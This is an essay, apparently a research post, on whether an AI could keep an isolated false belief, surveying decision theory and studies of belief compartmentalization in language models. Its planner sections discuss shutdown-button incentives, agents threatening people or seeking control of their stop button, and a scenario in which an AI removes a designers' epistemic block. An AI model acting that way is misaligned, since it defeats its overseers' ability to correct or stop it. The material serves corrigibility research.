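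This shows only that an ideal reasoner can't hold an isolated false belief permanently. A trader who earns 90p a day for a million days makes £900,000, a large but finite amount, so the definition allows the reasoner to be almost certain of the false sum for a million days, or for any other finite period.

The reasoner could even understand doubling in general during that time. A logical inductor learns patterns like 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6, and comes to expect each new case to be true by the time it reaches that point in the sequence, without waiting for a proof. But it may get any finite number of cases wrong along the way, and 222 + 222 could be one of them. So logical induction doesn't limit how wrong a reasoner can be about a single sum, or how many days the mistake can last, as long as it eventually ends.

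Language models are not logical inductors, and nobody has shown that training makes a model behave like one. We also can't use the theory to predict whether a model would correct its beliefs about baking cakes, because the right oven temperature can't be proved mathematically.

### Success and accurate world models

A result about action is more useful for beliefs about ovens. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate world model. They mean that someone could work out how the environment responds to the agent's actions just by observing which actions the agent chooses for different goals.

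Their agent operates in an environment with a finite number of states. It can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the odds that a given action leads from one state to another never change. A goal is a series of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest series. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it must have at least 90% of the best possible chance.

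An example shows the method of proof. Suppose a robot works in a bakery where cakes burn 80% of the time at 450°F. We tell it to choose one of two levers and then bake 100 cakes at that temperature. If it pulls the red lever, it succeeds when at most 50 cakes burn, and if it pulls the blue lever, it succeeds when more than 50 burn. The robot should pull the blue lever, because about 80 cakes will burn.

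A robot that believed only 5% of the cakes would burn would pull the red lever and almost certainly fail. If we repeat the test with limits other than 50, we can find the point where the robot switches levers, which is near 80 for a well-informed robot and near 5 for the misinformed one. This point is roughly the burn rate the robot is acting on, so a robot that does well whatever limit we set can't be acting on a rate far from the truth.

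If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and P̂ is the probability we work out from the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues show that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The error gets smaller as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and a maximum depth of 101, the formula gives these limits:

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the true probability |
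|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 471% |

So the agent must be roughly right about common events but can be badly wrong about rare ones. It could act as if something that happens once in a thousand tries never happens, or happens more than five times as often as it does. A false belief about a rare kind of oven fault could fall well within these limits.

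The false sum would conflict with the theorem if the agent ever had to act on it. Two pallets of 222 bricks always contain 444 bricks, so P is 1 and the formula allows no error. An agent that expected 555 bricks could choose an impossible goal and fail every time. But the theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions about what the agent knows or how it uses that information. An AI that said "555" but ordered the right number of bricks would still satisfy the theorem.

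The theorem also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. An AI that never had to plan ahead could therefore succeed without a world model for a falsehood to conflict with.

### Being right on average

A bigger gap for isolated beliefs is that the theorem requires the agent to do well at every goal in the test. Real agents are often good at most things and very bad at a few. Richens and colleagues tested this case by training agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of their agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the world models the researchers extracted were accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer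 goals.

A world model can have a low average error and still contain one serious mistake. With 20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states, the environment has 2,000 transition probabilities. Suppose an agent is certain that an action in one state leads to one result, when it always leads to another. Two of the agent's 2,000 probabilities are then wrong by 1, which adds only 0.001 to the average error. The agent could still be very capable if few of its goals depended on that action.

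A later result makes it somewhat harder for such a mistake to survive. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that we can extract an accurate model using much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives. For example, we could ask the bakery robot either to burn the next cake or to bake ten in a row without burning any. An agent therefore doesn't have to be good at as many things before its competence rules out large mistakes. For agents that don't choose at random, the error also shrinks faster as goals get longer. If we ignore constant factors, increasing the goal length n from 100 to 10,000 divides the original error limit by 10 and the new one by about 50.

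Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that make random choices, as long as δ is below one half. Without that condition, the robot could toss a coin to choose between the levers. That would always give it at least half the best possible chance of success, and we would learn nothing about what it expected the cakes to do. The proof assumes that the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

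The theorem still holds when the agent can't see everything in its environment, but only if we judge the agent by what really happens. An agent judged by what it can observe no longer needs an accurate model. For example, a bakery's oven dial might read exactly 100 degrees too high, and nobody there has another thermometer. A robot that believes cakes bake at 450°F will set the dial to 450, the oven will heat to 350, and the cakes will come out perfectly. The robot could bake there for years, and learn much more about baking, without finding any reason to change its belief.

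## What kind of agent could keep a false belief for good?

Yudkowsky expects general reasoning to expose a false sum, but he doesn't think it's impossible for a superintelligence to believe one. In a September 2021 online conversation about how hard it is to make AI safe, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether his view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple, robust methods that really work, without the clever-sounding ones that work on weaker systems but fail on superintelligent ones. Someone with that book, he said, could write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5.

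One reader found this horrifying and tried to work out what a mind that permanently believed 2 + 2 = 5 would be like. It could never rely on that belief in a calculation, so it would have to work around it with other sums every time. When it examined its own thinking, it would have to overlook these workarounds or approve of them for some false reason. That reason would be connected to its other beliefs, so the error would no longer be isolated. It would also need an answer for every other mind that pointed out the mistake.

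But 2 + 2 is an extreme case, because anyone who counts things encounters it constantly. An agent would need much less effort to keep a false belief about something that comes up less often.

### Beliefs the agent never tests

Suppose a bakery's AI believes that the oven will catch fire if anyone sets it below 400°F. It bakes everything quickly at 450°F, and the cakes are acceptable. The belief affects what the AI does every day, but the AI never sees evidence against it, because it avoids the lower temperatures that would show the oven is safe.

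*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes the same pattern in games. Each player makes the best move given their beliefs about the other players. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game, but they may be wrong about what would happen if someone moved differently. However often the players repeat the game, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs, so a player can keep a false belief without ignoring any evidence.

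An agent that experiments will lose some false beliefs but not others, according to *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003). Its main example is a law from the Code of Hammurabi that made an accused man leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and he took the accuser's house. The law seems to depend on the false belief that guilty people are more likely to drown. Telling everyone that lightning strikes criminals would have been much simpler, since it requires no accusers or river.

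Young people would test the lightning story by committing a few crimes. They would find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and carry on committing them. But testing the river requires a false accusation, which someone can make only after a crime. Crimes are rare while people believe in the river, so a young accuser who discovered the truth might wait years for a chance to use it, and the experiment isn't worth the risk.

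The lightning belief is one step away from normal life, and the river belief is two steps away. The paper proves that, in a class of simple games, false beliefs two or more steps away can last even among rational and very patient learners. People also do unusual things by accident, so the paper concludes more cautiously that beliefs like the one about the river last longer than beliefs like the one about lightning. For a bakery AI, the equivalent might be a false belief about how the oven behaves below 400°F during a power cut.

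### Dogmatic priors

Even an ideal learner can keep a false belief indefinitely. AIXI is a theoretical agent, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that considers every environment a computer program could produce. It starts with a degree of belief in each one, called its prior, updates perfectly on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a bad prior can trap AIXI in this way.

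Under their "dogmatic prior", AIXI starts out almost certain that it lives in a world with a kind of hell. This world behaves normally while AIXI follows a particular policy, but gives it no reward ever again once it does anything else. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and let ε be a small number such as 0.01. Leike and Hutter give the hell hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary hypotheses a combined weight of ε/2. Then:

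1. AIXI's degree of belief in hell is 1/2 divided by (1/2 + ε/2), which equals 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%.
2. While AIXI follows the policy, both sides predict exactly the same observations. Nothing it sees favours either of them, so the figure stays at 99%.
3. Leaving the policy earns nothing if hell is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so AIXI values it at no more than ε/(1 + ε), which is just under 0.01.
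4. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it.

If the policy is to bake at 450°F for an average reward of 0.3, AIXI will do so forever, even if 350°F would earn 0.9. It could read a thousand reports from bakers who succeeded at 350°F without changing its mind, because the hell hypothesis implies only that AIXI itself will suffer and predicts those reports too. Leike and Hutter say that AIXI abandons the policy only when it expects so little reward from it that it has almost nothing to lose.

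*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a dogmatic agent that predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. But Leike and Hutter's theorem covers every policy that a computer could follow, including an excellent one that happens to avoid a single oven setting. The arithmetic also works if AIXI expects hell only from that setting. So a very capable agent could hold one such belief permanently, act on it, and still update correctly on everything it saw.

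*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can ease the problem. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes each one, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. A dogmatic baker using this method would pick an ordinary hypothesis about once in every hundred draws. It would eventually try 350°F, and nothing terrible would happen.

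### Mistakes that cost too little to find

An agent might also be able to check a belief but reasonably choose not to. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, treat thinking as an action with benefits and drawbacks like any other. In their example, Professor Moriarty arranges for someone to offer Dr Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a roundabout way of saying that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it isn't both. Watson doesn't immediately see the contradiction and thinks the sentence might well be true.

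Watson can take the bet, refuse it, or think about part of the sentence first. Under Elga and Rayo's rule, he should choose the option with the highest expected value, given the beliefs available to him at that moment. He is likely to learn something useful by thinking a little, so he examines the sentence piece by piece, finds the contradiction and declines the bet.

An AI following the same rule can also choose not to think. Suppose a false belief makes the AI lose 5 units of value once in every 10,000 decisions, and each check of the belief makes it lose 0.01 units. The average loss from the mistake is 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005 units per decision, so checking before every decision would lose 20 times as much as the mistake does.

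However, an AI that remembers the result needs to check only once. In Elga and Rayo's model, each logical discovery reaches every fragment of the agent's mind and stays there. The benefit of a single check would then make up for the effort after 20 decisions. Egan thinks it is far too demanding to expect an insight to spread so widely. If it reaches only the fragment in use, the AI has to make the same discovery again in the others. A language model with fixed weights has a similar problem, because it loses the result when the conversation ends. If its typical conversation includes fewer than 20 relevant decisions, checking isn't worth the effort.

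The AI may also not know which belief to check. If one of its million beliefs is wrong, checking them all would take 10,000 units, and it would have to make 20 million decisions before correcting the error made up for that.

The problem is worse if the AI is certain of the falsehood. It then expects a check to reveal nothing, so even one that takes very little effort seems like a waste. If Watson had been sure that Moriarty's sentence was true, he would have had no reason to think about it, and would have lost his £5. Egan points out that a choice can be the best one given what has come to mind and still be a mistake. In his example, he works on his comments when he has promised to collect the children from school. Working is the best option given what he is thinking about, but he ought to be thinking about the promise.

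Deciding whether to check also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to think about that decision. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this regress and accept that at some point an agent just has to choose.

A false belief that lasts only because checking it isn't worth the effort is unlikely to be permanent, because that can change. If faster hardware cut the effort of a check from 0.01 to 0.0001 units, it would be worth checking before every decision. The mistake would also do more harm if the AI took on work that used the belief more often. This protection should weaken as AIs become more capable, because they will probably think with less effort and take on more work.

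### False assumptions in the planner

Designers could leave an AI's beliefs accurate and put the false assumption into the way it chooses actions. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but an AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would not.

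Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, develop a version they call effective disbelief. Suppose two agents can bet on a fair coin, winning £1 on tails and losing £99 on heads. One agent is certain that the coin will land tails. The other knows the true odds, but its designers have fixed its reward at zero whenever the coin lands heads.

| Agent | Expected reward if it bets | Expected reward if it doesn't |
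|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | −£49 | £0 |
| Certain of tails | £1 | £0 |
| Knows the odds, but heads always pays zero | 50p | £0 |

The last two agents both take the bet. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this holds generally. Let Z be an event whose probability the agent can't influence, and let I be 1 if Z happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that wants to maximise a reward R and treats Z as impossible will behave exactly like an agent that knows the true probability of Z and maximises

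R′ = I × c + (1 − I) × R

where c is any constant.

A false assumption of this kind can be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks only 1% of guests, so the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband and selling more drinks. The designers can fix this by counting the robot's reward only when a human checks. The robot still correctly estimates the chance of a check at 1%, but it behaves as if a human will check every guest and gives wristbands only to people it classifies as adults.

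*Utility vs Probability*, a post that combines several such ideas, explains why designers might prefer a reward rule to changing what the AI believes. It warns that false beliefs in an AI "may not be stable". Evidence can't refute a reward rule, because the rule isn't a claim about the world.

Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning puts the false assumption in the model the AI plans with. The AI learns about the real world as accurately as it can, but it plans with a second, deliberately altered model, in which pressing its stop button has no effect on its ability to act. It then carries out the plan that is best in the altered model in the real world. Such an AI could know all about the button and still have no direct reason to protect it.

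A commenter asked Holtman how designers would find the idea "I get turned off" inside a model that the AI had learned. The commenter added that the AI might reinvent the idea after they deleted it, or might represent it in four unconnected ways. Holtman replied that programmers would write the relevant part of the planning model by hand, so they wouldn't have to search through what the AI had learned.

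### When the assumption affects other decisions

Holtman admits that the AI could still have indirect reasons to control the button. An AI that wants paperclips might plan to threaten people until they help make paperclips. If its planning model correctly predicts that people would try to press the button, the AI will expect the threats to work better once nobody can reach it, even though the model is wrong about what the button does.

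In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman simulated an agent that makes cars and builds a small mechanical arm to press its own stop button if it loses a gamble. If it wins, it can make 20 cars, twice the usual number, and if it loses, it makes none. One kind of indifferent agent always gambles, even when the odds are bad. It plans on the false assumption that nothing will press the button, and because the arm presses the button only after a loss, the agent is in effect also assuming that it will win. Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the agent can influence whether something presses the button.

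Other versions fail in more ordinary ways. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which an agent that shuts down receives whatever it would have expected to earn after reaching the button. The agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching the button, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that the difficulty is general. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to make someone press a shutdown button, or to prevent it, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

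Reward rules can be unstable too. Armstrong and O'Rourke have a method for switching an agent from one goal to another, which uses an extra reward to stop the agent from preparing for the switch. They concede that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting this extra reward, so it has no reason to keep it.

### Believing or only acting as if?

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent has a false belief or an unusual goal. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes an investor, Bart, who buys bonds instead of shares. He might hate losing money, or he might overestimate the chance of losing it, and we can't tell which from his purchases alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem is an exact version of the same problem.

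Asking an agent for its forecast may not reveal whether it knows the coin's true odds. Suppose we reward accurate forecasts. The agent that knows the odds gets the same reward on heads whatever it forecasts, so it does best to say that the coin is certain to land tails. But if its designers restored the normal reward for heads, it would immediately stop taking bad bets, while the agent that was certain of tails would keep taking them. Researchers could also tell the two agents apart if they could read the probabilities inside them.

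By this standard, the wristband robot doesn't believe that a human checks everyone. It has the correct figure and would use it if its reward changed. Holtman's planner is a harder case, because it has two models of the button and chooses every action with the false one. On Stalnaker's view, which ties belief to action, we could say that it believes the button does nothing. But anyone who could read its accurate model would still find the right answer there, so a single machine can act as if something is true without thinking that it is. Acting as if the button does nothing may be enough for designers who only want the AI to leave it alone.

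### An agent built not to ask

The remaining possibility is an AI that doesn't look into the subject at all. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers how to build an AI that doesn't model some part of reality and doesn't want to. Designers might want this to keep an AI from modelling people closely enough to manipulate them. An exclusion leaves the AI ignorant rather than mistaken, but it could protect a false belief the AI already had.

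Yudkowsky asks how an AI could be excellent at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. Your electricity bill, the noises under the kitchen floor and the time you spend downstairs all depend partly on what is in the basement. An AI trained to predict those things would probably build something that works like a model of it.

The same problem arises in mathematics. Suppose we want a brilliant mathematician who never learns whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so it is divisible by 9, and the mathematician would have to avoid adding them up. The mathematician would also need some way to multiply 3 by 111 without noticing that the answer shows 333 is not prime.

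When Yudkowsky wrote this, nobody had investigated how to make an exclusion that an AI would keep after reflecting on it. He added that a practical exclusion might not have to be perfect. It might be enough for the AI to model people crudely and be slightly worse at predicting everything connected with them.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that even a well-meant exclusion may not last. It describes an AI whose designers have stopped it from thinking about distant superintelligences, in case one of them manipulates it. As the AI becomes more intelligent, it notices that its thoughts always stop at this subject. Its designers seem to have put the block there to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence posing as the designers could have put it there instead. The AI can't rule this out while the block is in place,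 so it removes the block out of loyalty to the real designers.

The post offers only this scenario and concedes there are obvious objections to generalising from it. Still, the AI in the story can become suspicious just by noticing a gap in its own thinking, without any evidence about distant superintelligences. To prevent that, the designers would also have to keep the AI from examining part of its own mind, which would make it harder for the AI to find its other mistakes.

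## Do language models already keep beliefs in separate compartments?

Designers who want to isolate part of an AI's mind from the rest may find that training has partly isolated it already. Suppose a language model learns in fine-tuning that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* (researchers invented both the director and the film). The model can then say what Barrington directed, but it usually can't say who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

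Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. Jack had the same trouble when he couldn't name the neighbour in apartment 23-H. The curse affects facts stored in a model's weights, while models can use facts in the prompt much more flexibly.

### Facts that work in one direction

The curse comes partly from how models learn. Training usually rewards a model for predicting the next word from the words before it, so a sentence that begins with Barrington gives the model practice at recalling the film from the director, but not the director from the film. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared this method with two others that hide some of the words, sometimes including the director's name, and have the model fill them in. They showed the models many facts in both directions, so that the models could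 learn that such facts were reversible, and then tested the models on facts shown in only one direction.

Models trained the ordinary way scored close to zero on the reversed questions. On invented celebrities like Barrington, models trained with the two alternatives scored 86% and 45%. But when the researchers never hid the director's name, so the model never had to supply it, the score fell to 0%. The successful models seem to have learned the reversed fact by practicing producing the name, rather than by working it out from the original.

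The models' internal activity supported the same conclusion. If a model stored a single fact that it could read in both directions, its activity for the two questions should be unusually similar. Instead, the two patterns of activity were far apart, and a simple classifier found no step between them that was specific to reversals. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored two entries, one for each direction. However, their largest model had only 4 billion weights, and the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between the entries.

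If larger models store facts this way too, they could hold a false entry alongside a true one. A model might say that Barrington directed the film, but name somebody else when asked who its director was.

### Facts that don't combine

Models can also fail to draw a conclusion from two facts they learned separately. Suppose one document says that Mr Finch owns the Blue Door bakery, and another says that the Blue Door bakery is in Leeds. A model has to combine these facts to work out which city Mr Finch's bakery is in.

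*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested whether language models can combine separate facts. The models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, were fine-tuned on invented facts so that they couldn't have already seen the combined answer. They did well when they could write out their reasoning first. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew.

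Newer models are much better at combining real facts. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly without written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer questions with more steps. For one question, it had to identify the last capital city on the Danube, the inventor that city's airport is named after, the number of letters in his surname, and the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in 35 of 50 attempts without written reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

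These successes don't show that a model can silently combine two facts it met only in separate fine-tuning documents, because real facts appear in many documents and many combinations. But even the older failure does little to isolate a single false belief. Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F adds one new claim to many familiar facts about ovens, and models could already combine a new fact with familiar ones in 2024. Two implanted falsehoods might be easier to keep apart from each other.

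### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for facts that models had stored but couldn't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to that fact and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two of them reversed.

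By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25 to 33% without written reasoning or other extra thinking. Models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure to recall stored knowledge.

The test makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passed all four. The multiple-choice result is also compatible with separate entries. When Oasis is among the options, the model can look up where Oasis first played, so it doesn't need an entry that leads from the club to the band.

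### Do a model's answers fit together?

Smolin and Wilder found much more unity when they used a single degree of belief to predict a model's responses. For the best models, the probability a model gave when asked captured over 90% of the predictive power of a number inferred from all the other responses. These models' stated beliefs were therefore a good guide to their decisions.

Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two numbers. This should improve the predictions if one fragment of the model produces its forecasts and another makes its decisions, but it made no detectable difference.

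This is good evidence against one kind of division. However, the prompt contained all the information about each case, such as a patient's medical details. The models used that information consistently, but this doesn't show that they connect facts they learned from different documents.

### How secure is each belief?

A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be less secure. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of security in 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (another word for weights). They used statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean, and proceeded as follows:

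1. Use a truth probe to sort the statements into those the model treats as true, as false, or as neither.
2. Take a statement P that it treats as true, and pair P with every other statement x that it doesn't treat as false.
3. Probe the model's activity on the sentence "Given x, P" to estimate Pr(P | x), the probability of P supposing x.
4. Count how often this stays above a threshold t, which is the lowest probability of any statement the model treats as true.

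The stability of P is then

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

If P stays above the threshold for 88 of 100 other statements, its stability is 0.88. The typical average was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for drugs. A model's confidence in a statement by itself explained less than half of the variation in stability.

Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that a model held with similar confidence but different stability, and challenged the model about each one three times. Its confidence in the less stable belief changed more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the evidence was clear in only 11 of them, and in one it clearly pointed the other way.

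The measure can't distinguish a well-supported belief from an isolated one, which would score a perfect 1 because nothing else the model accepted could affect it. A low score is also hard to interpret, because most of the paired statements have little to do with each other. Supposing that Surat is in India shouldn't make a model doubt that Oslo is in Norway. If it does, the model's beliefs are too poorly separated, which is the opposite of compartmentalized.

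Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) found a stronger version of this effect in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They gave 16 models a hundred statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and then asked about real ones. In the worst case, a model rejected 36% of the true statements it had previously accepted. Statements from well-known fiction, such as those about SpongeBob's home town of Bikini Bottom, caused far fewer of these reversals. Models apparently keep familiar fiction fairly separate from fact, but are more easily confused by unfamiliar inventions.

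### Correct answers with little around them

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, studied true beliefs that may be nearly isolated. They found 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One question was who the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union was in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on the wrong mathematician, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

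To predict which answers would survive, they asked about roughly eight related facts for each main question. If p is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the related ones, the score is

p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

A model that always answers the main question correctly, but answers two related questions correctly only 90% and 40% of the time, scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In a milder test of pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 18% on the facts with the highest scores and by 29% on those with the lowest. Three other models showed similar differences.

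So a model can answer a question correctly every time despite having learned little about the surrounding subject, and such answers are easier to change. Familiarity may explain part of this, since a model trained on a lot of text about Viana will have learned more related facts and also seen the main one more often. If the same is true of falsehoods, those with the fewest connections to the model's other beliefs should be the easiest to correct through conversation.

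### Choices that were never fixed

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models played a version of twenty questions. One model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten named things, and another questioned it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model which option it had chosen. In nearly every game, the choice changed at least once. The table shows how often it changed from one turn to the next.

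| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Named things | Named things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | not tested | 23% | not tested |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

These are older models, and the game tests a choice, not a belief about the world. The changes also don't require a divided mind, because a model may never have settled on an option and may have found one that fitted the conversation each time someone asked. Luo and colleagues report that the choice stayed the same only if it was written into the conversation. An observer who saw only the inconsistent answers might think the model had several hidden beliefs when it had none.

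### A shared workspace

The best evidence that different parts of a model's thinking are connected comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper its researchers published in July 2026, argues that the concepts a model could put into words form a small shared workspace. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a channel they can all read.

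To find the workspace, the researchers worked out which pattern of internal activity makes Claude more likely to say each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later on. They averaged across a thousand texts to separate what Claude could talk about in general from what it was about to say in a particular text. About 25 of these patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's internal activity.

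The researchers could then swap one pattern for another. When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" activates, though the word isn't in the text. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

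Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. The method was less reliable in a wider test that included months, animals and numbers, where 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength.

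Much of what Claude does bypasses the workspace. In one experiment, researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted sentence of real French.

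Claude briefly had something very like an isolated false belief. The falsehood controlled what Claude said about the language, but Claude's writing still relied on accurate information outside the workspace. The cyclist who turns correctly but explains it wrongly is divided in much the same way. The falsehood wasn't isolated from inference, though, because it also changed Claude's answers about greetings and currencies. A false belief in the workspace can affect many kinds of reasoning. If a false state outside the workspace affected Claude's writing without ever entering its explanations, it would be more like one of Stich's subdoxastic states than a belief.

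Information outside the workspace can enter it. Claude tracks the length of a line of text to know where to break it, but number words become active in the workspace only when a task requires Claude to report or reason with the count. The method finds only concepts that match single items in Claude's vocabulary, so the workspace may be larger than the part it detects.

### Separate stores, failed retrieval or different characters?

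A model that knows where Oasis first played, but can't say who first played at the Boardwalk, might have separate entries for the two directions and be missing one. It might have a single entry and fail to find it. Or it might be answering as a character who doesn't know much about music. These explanations make different predictions:

- If the stores are separate, changing one entry should leave the other as it was.
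- If retrieval has failed, a better cue or more thought should bring the fact back.
- If the model is playing different characters, its answers should depend on who it is speaking as, and should agree with each other while it stays in one role.

Coda-Forno and colleagues' results favour separate entries in small models, and Calderon and colleagues' favour failed retrieval in large ones. Both could be right. A model with an entry that leads only from the band to the club will struggle to start from the club, but with more thought it could try one band after another until it reached Oasis. Researchers could test this more cleanly by implanting a false fact in one direction and then asking about it in the other.

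The shared workspace handles information after the model has retrieved it, so it doesn't settle whether the model stores beliefs separately. Claude can use one pattern for "France" in every kind of question even if its weights store "Paris is the capital of France" separately from "the capital of France is Paris".

There is less evidence about characters. Smolin and Wilder distinguish between a model, a single conversation and a persona, but they tested only the first two. They had models write several pieces of reasoning about the same patient, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had been given. Two copies of a model can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient without anyone asking them to play different roles.

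According to Anthropic, when Claude does play a role, the patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" become active at the start of each turn. This suggests that Claude keeps track of the pretence rather than simply switching to another set of beliefs. A model's usual character may still matter when other agents press it to agree, since an agreeable model could repeat their mistake without losing the right answer. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3 to reconsider, its loss of accuracy on the poorly connected facts shrank from 29% to 16%. The correct answer must often have been available already, but this doesn't show whether the model had failed to find it or had gone along with the others.

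### Do stronger models and written reasoning help?

Stronger models are more consistent in their decisions. Smolin and Wilder presented models with the same choice, sometimes as a bet and sometimes as a weighing of costs. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the choice was presented as a bet. The strongest models showed almost no difference between the two versions.

A model's size alone seems to matter less. Dies and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and how stable a model's beliefs are. In the Qwen2.5 family, models with 72 billion parameters showed about the same gap between well-connected and poorly connected facts as models with 1.5 billion. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models store more facts but aren't necessarily better at recalling them. But many of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply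 to the strongest models of late 2026.

Written reasoning helps most when a model has the facts it needs but hasn't connected them. The model can write down one fact and use it as a cue to recall the next. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models that did extra thinking recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The thinking helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions. Writing can also partly replace the workspace. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the workspace's most active patterns, Claude did much better on maths problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly.

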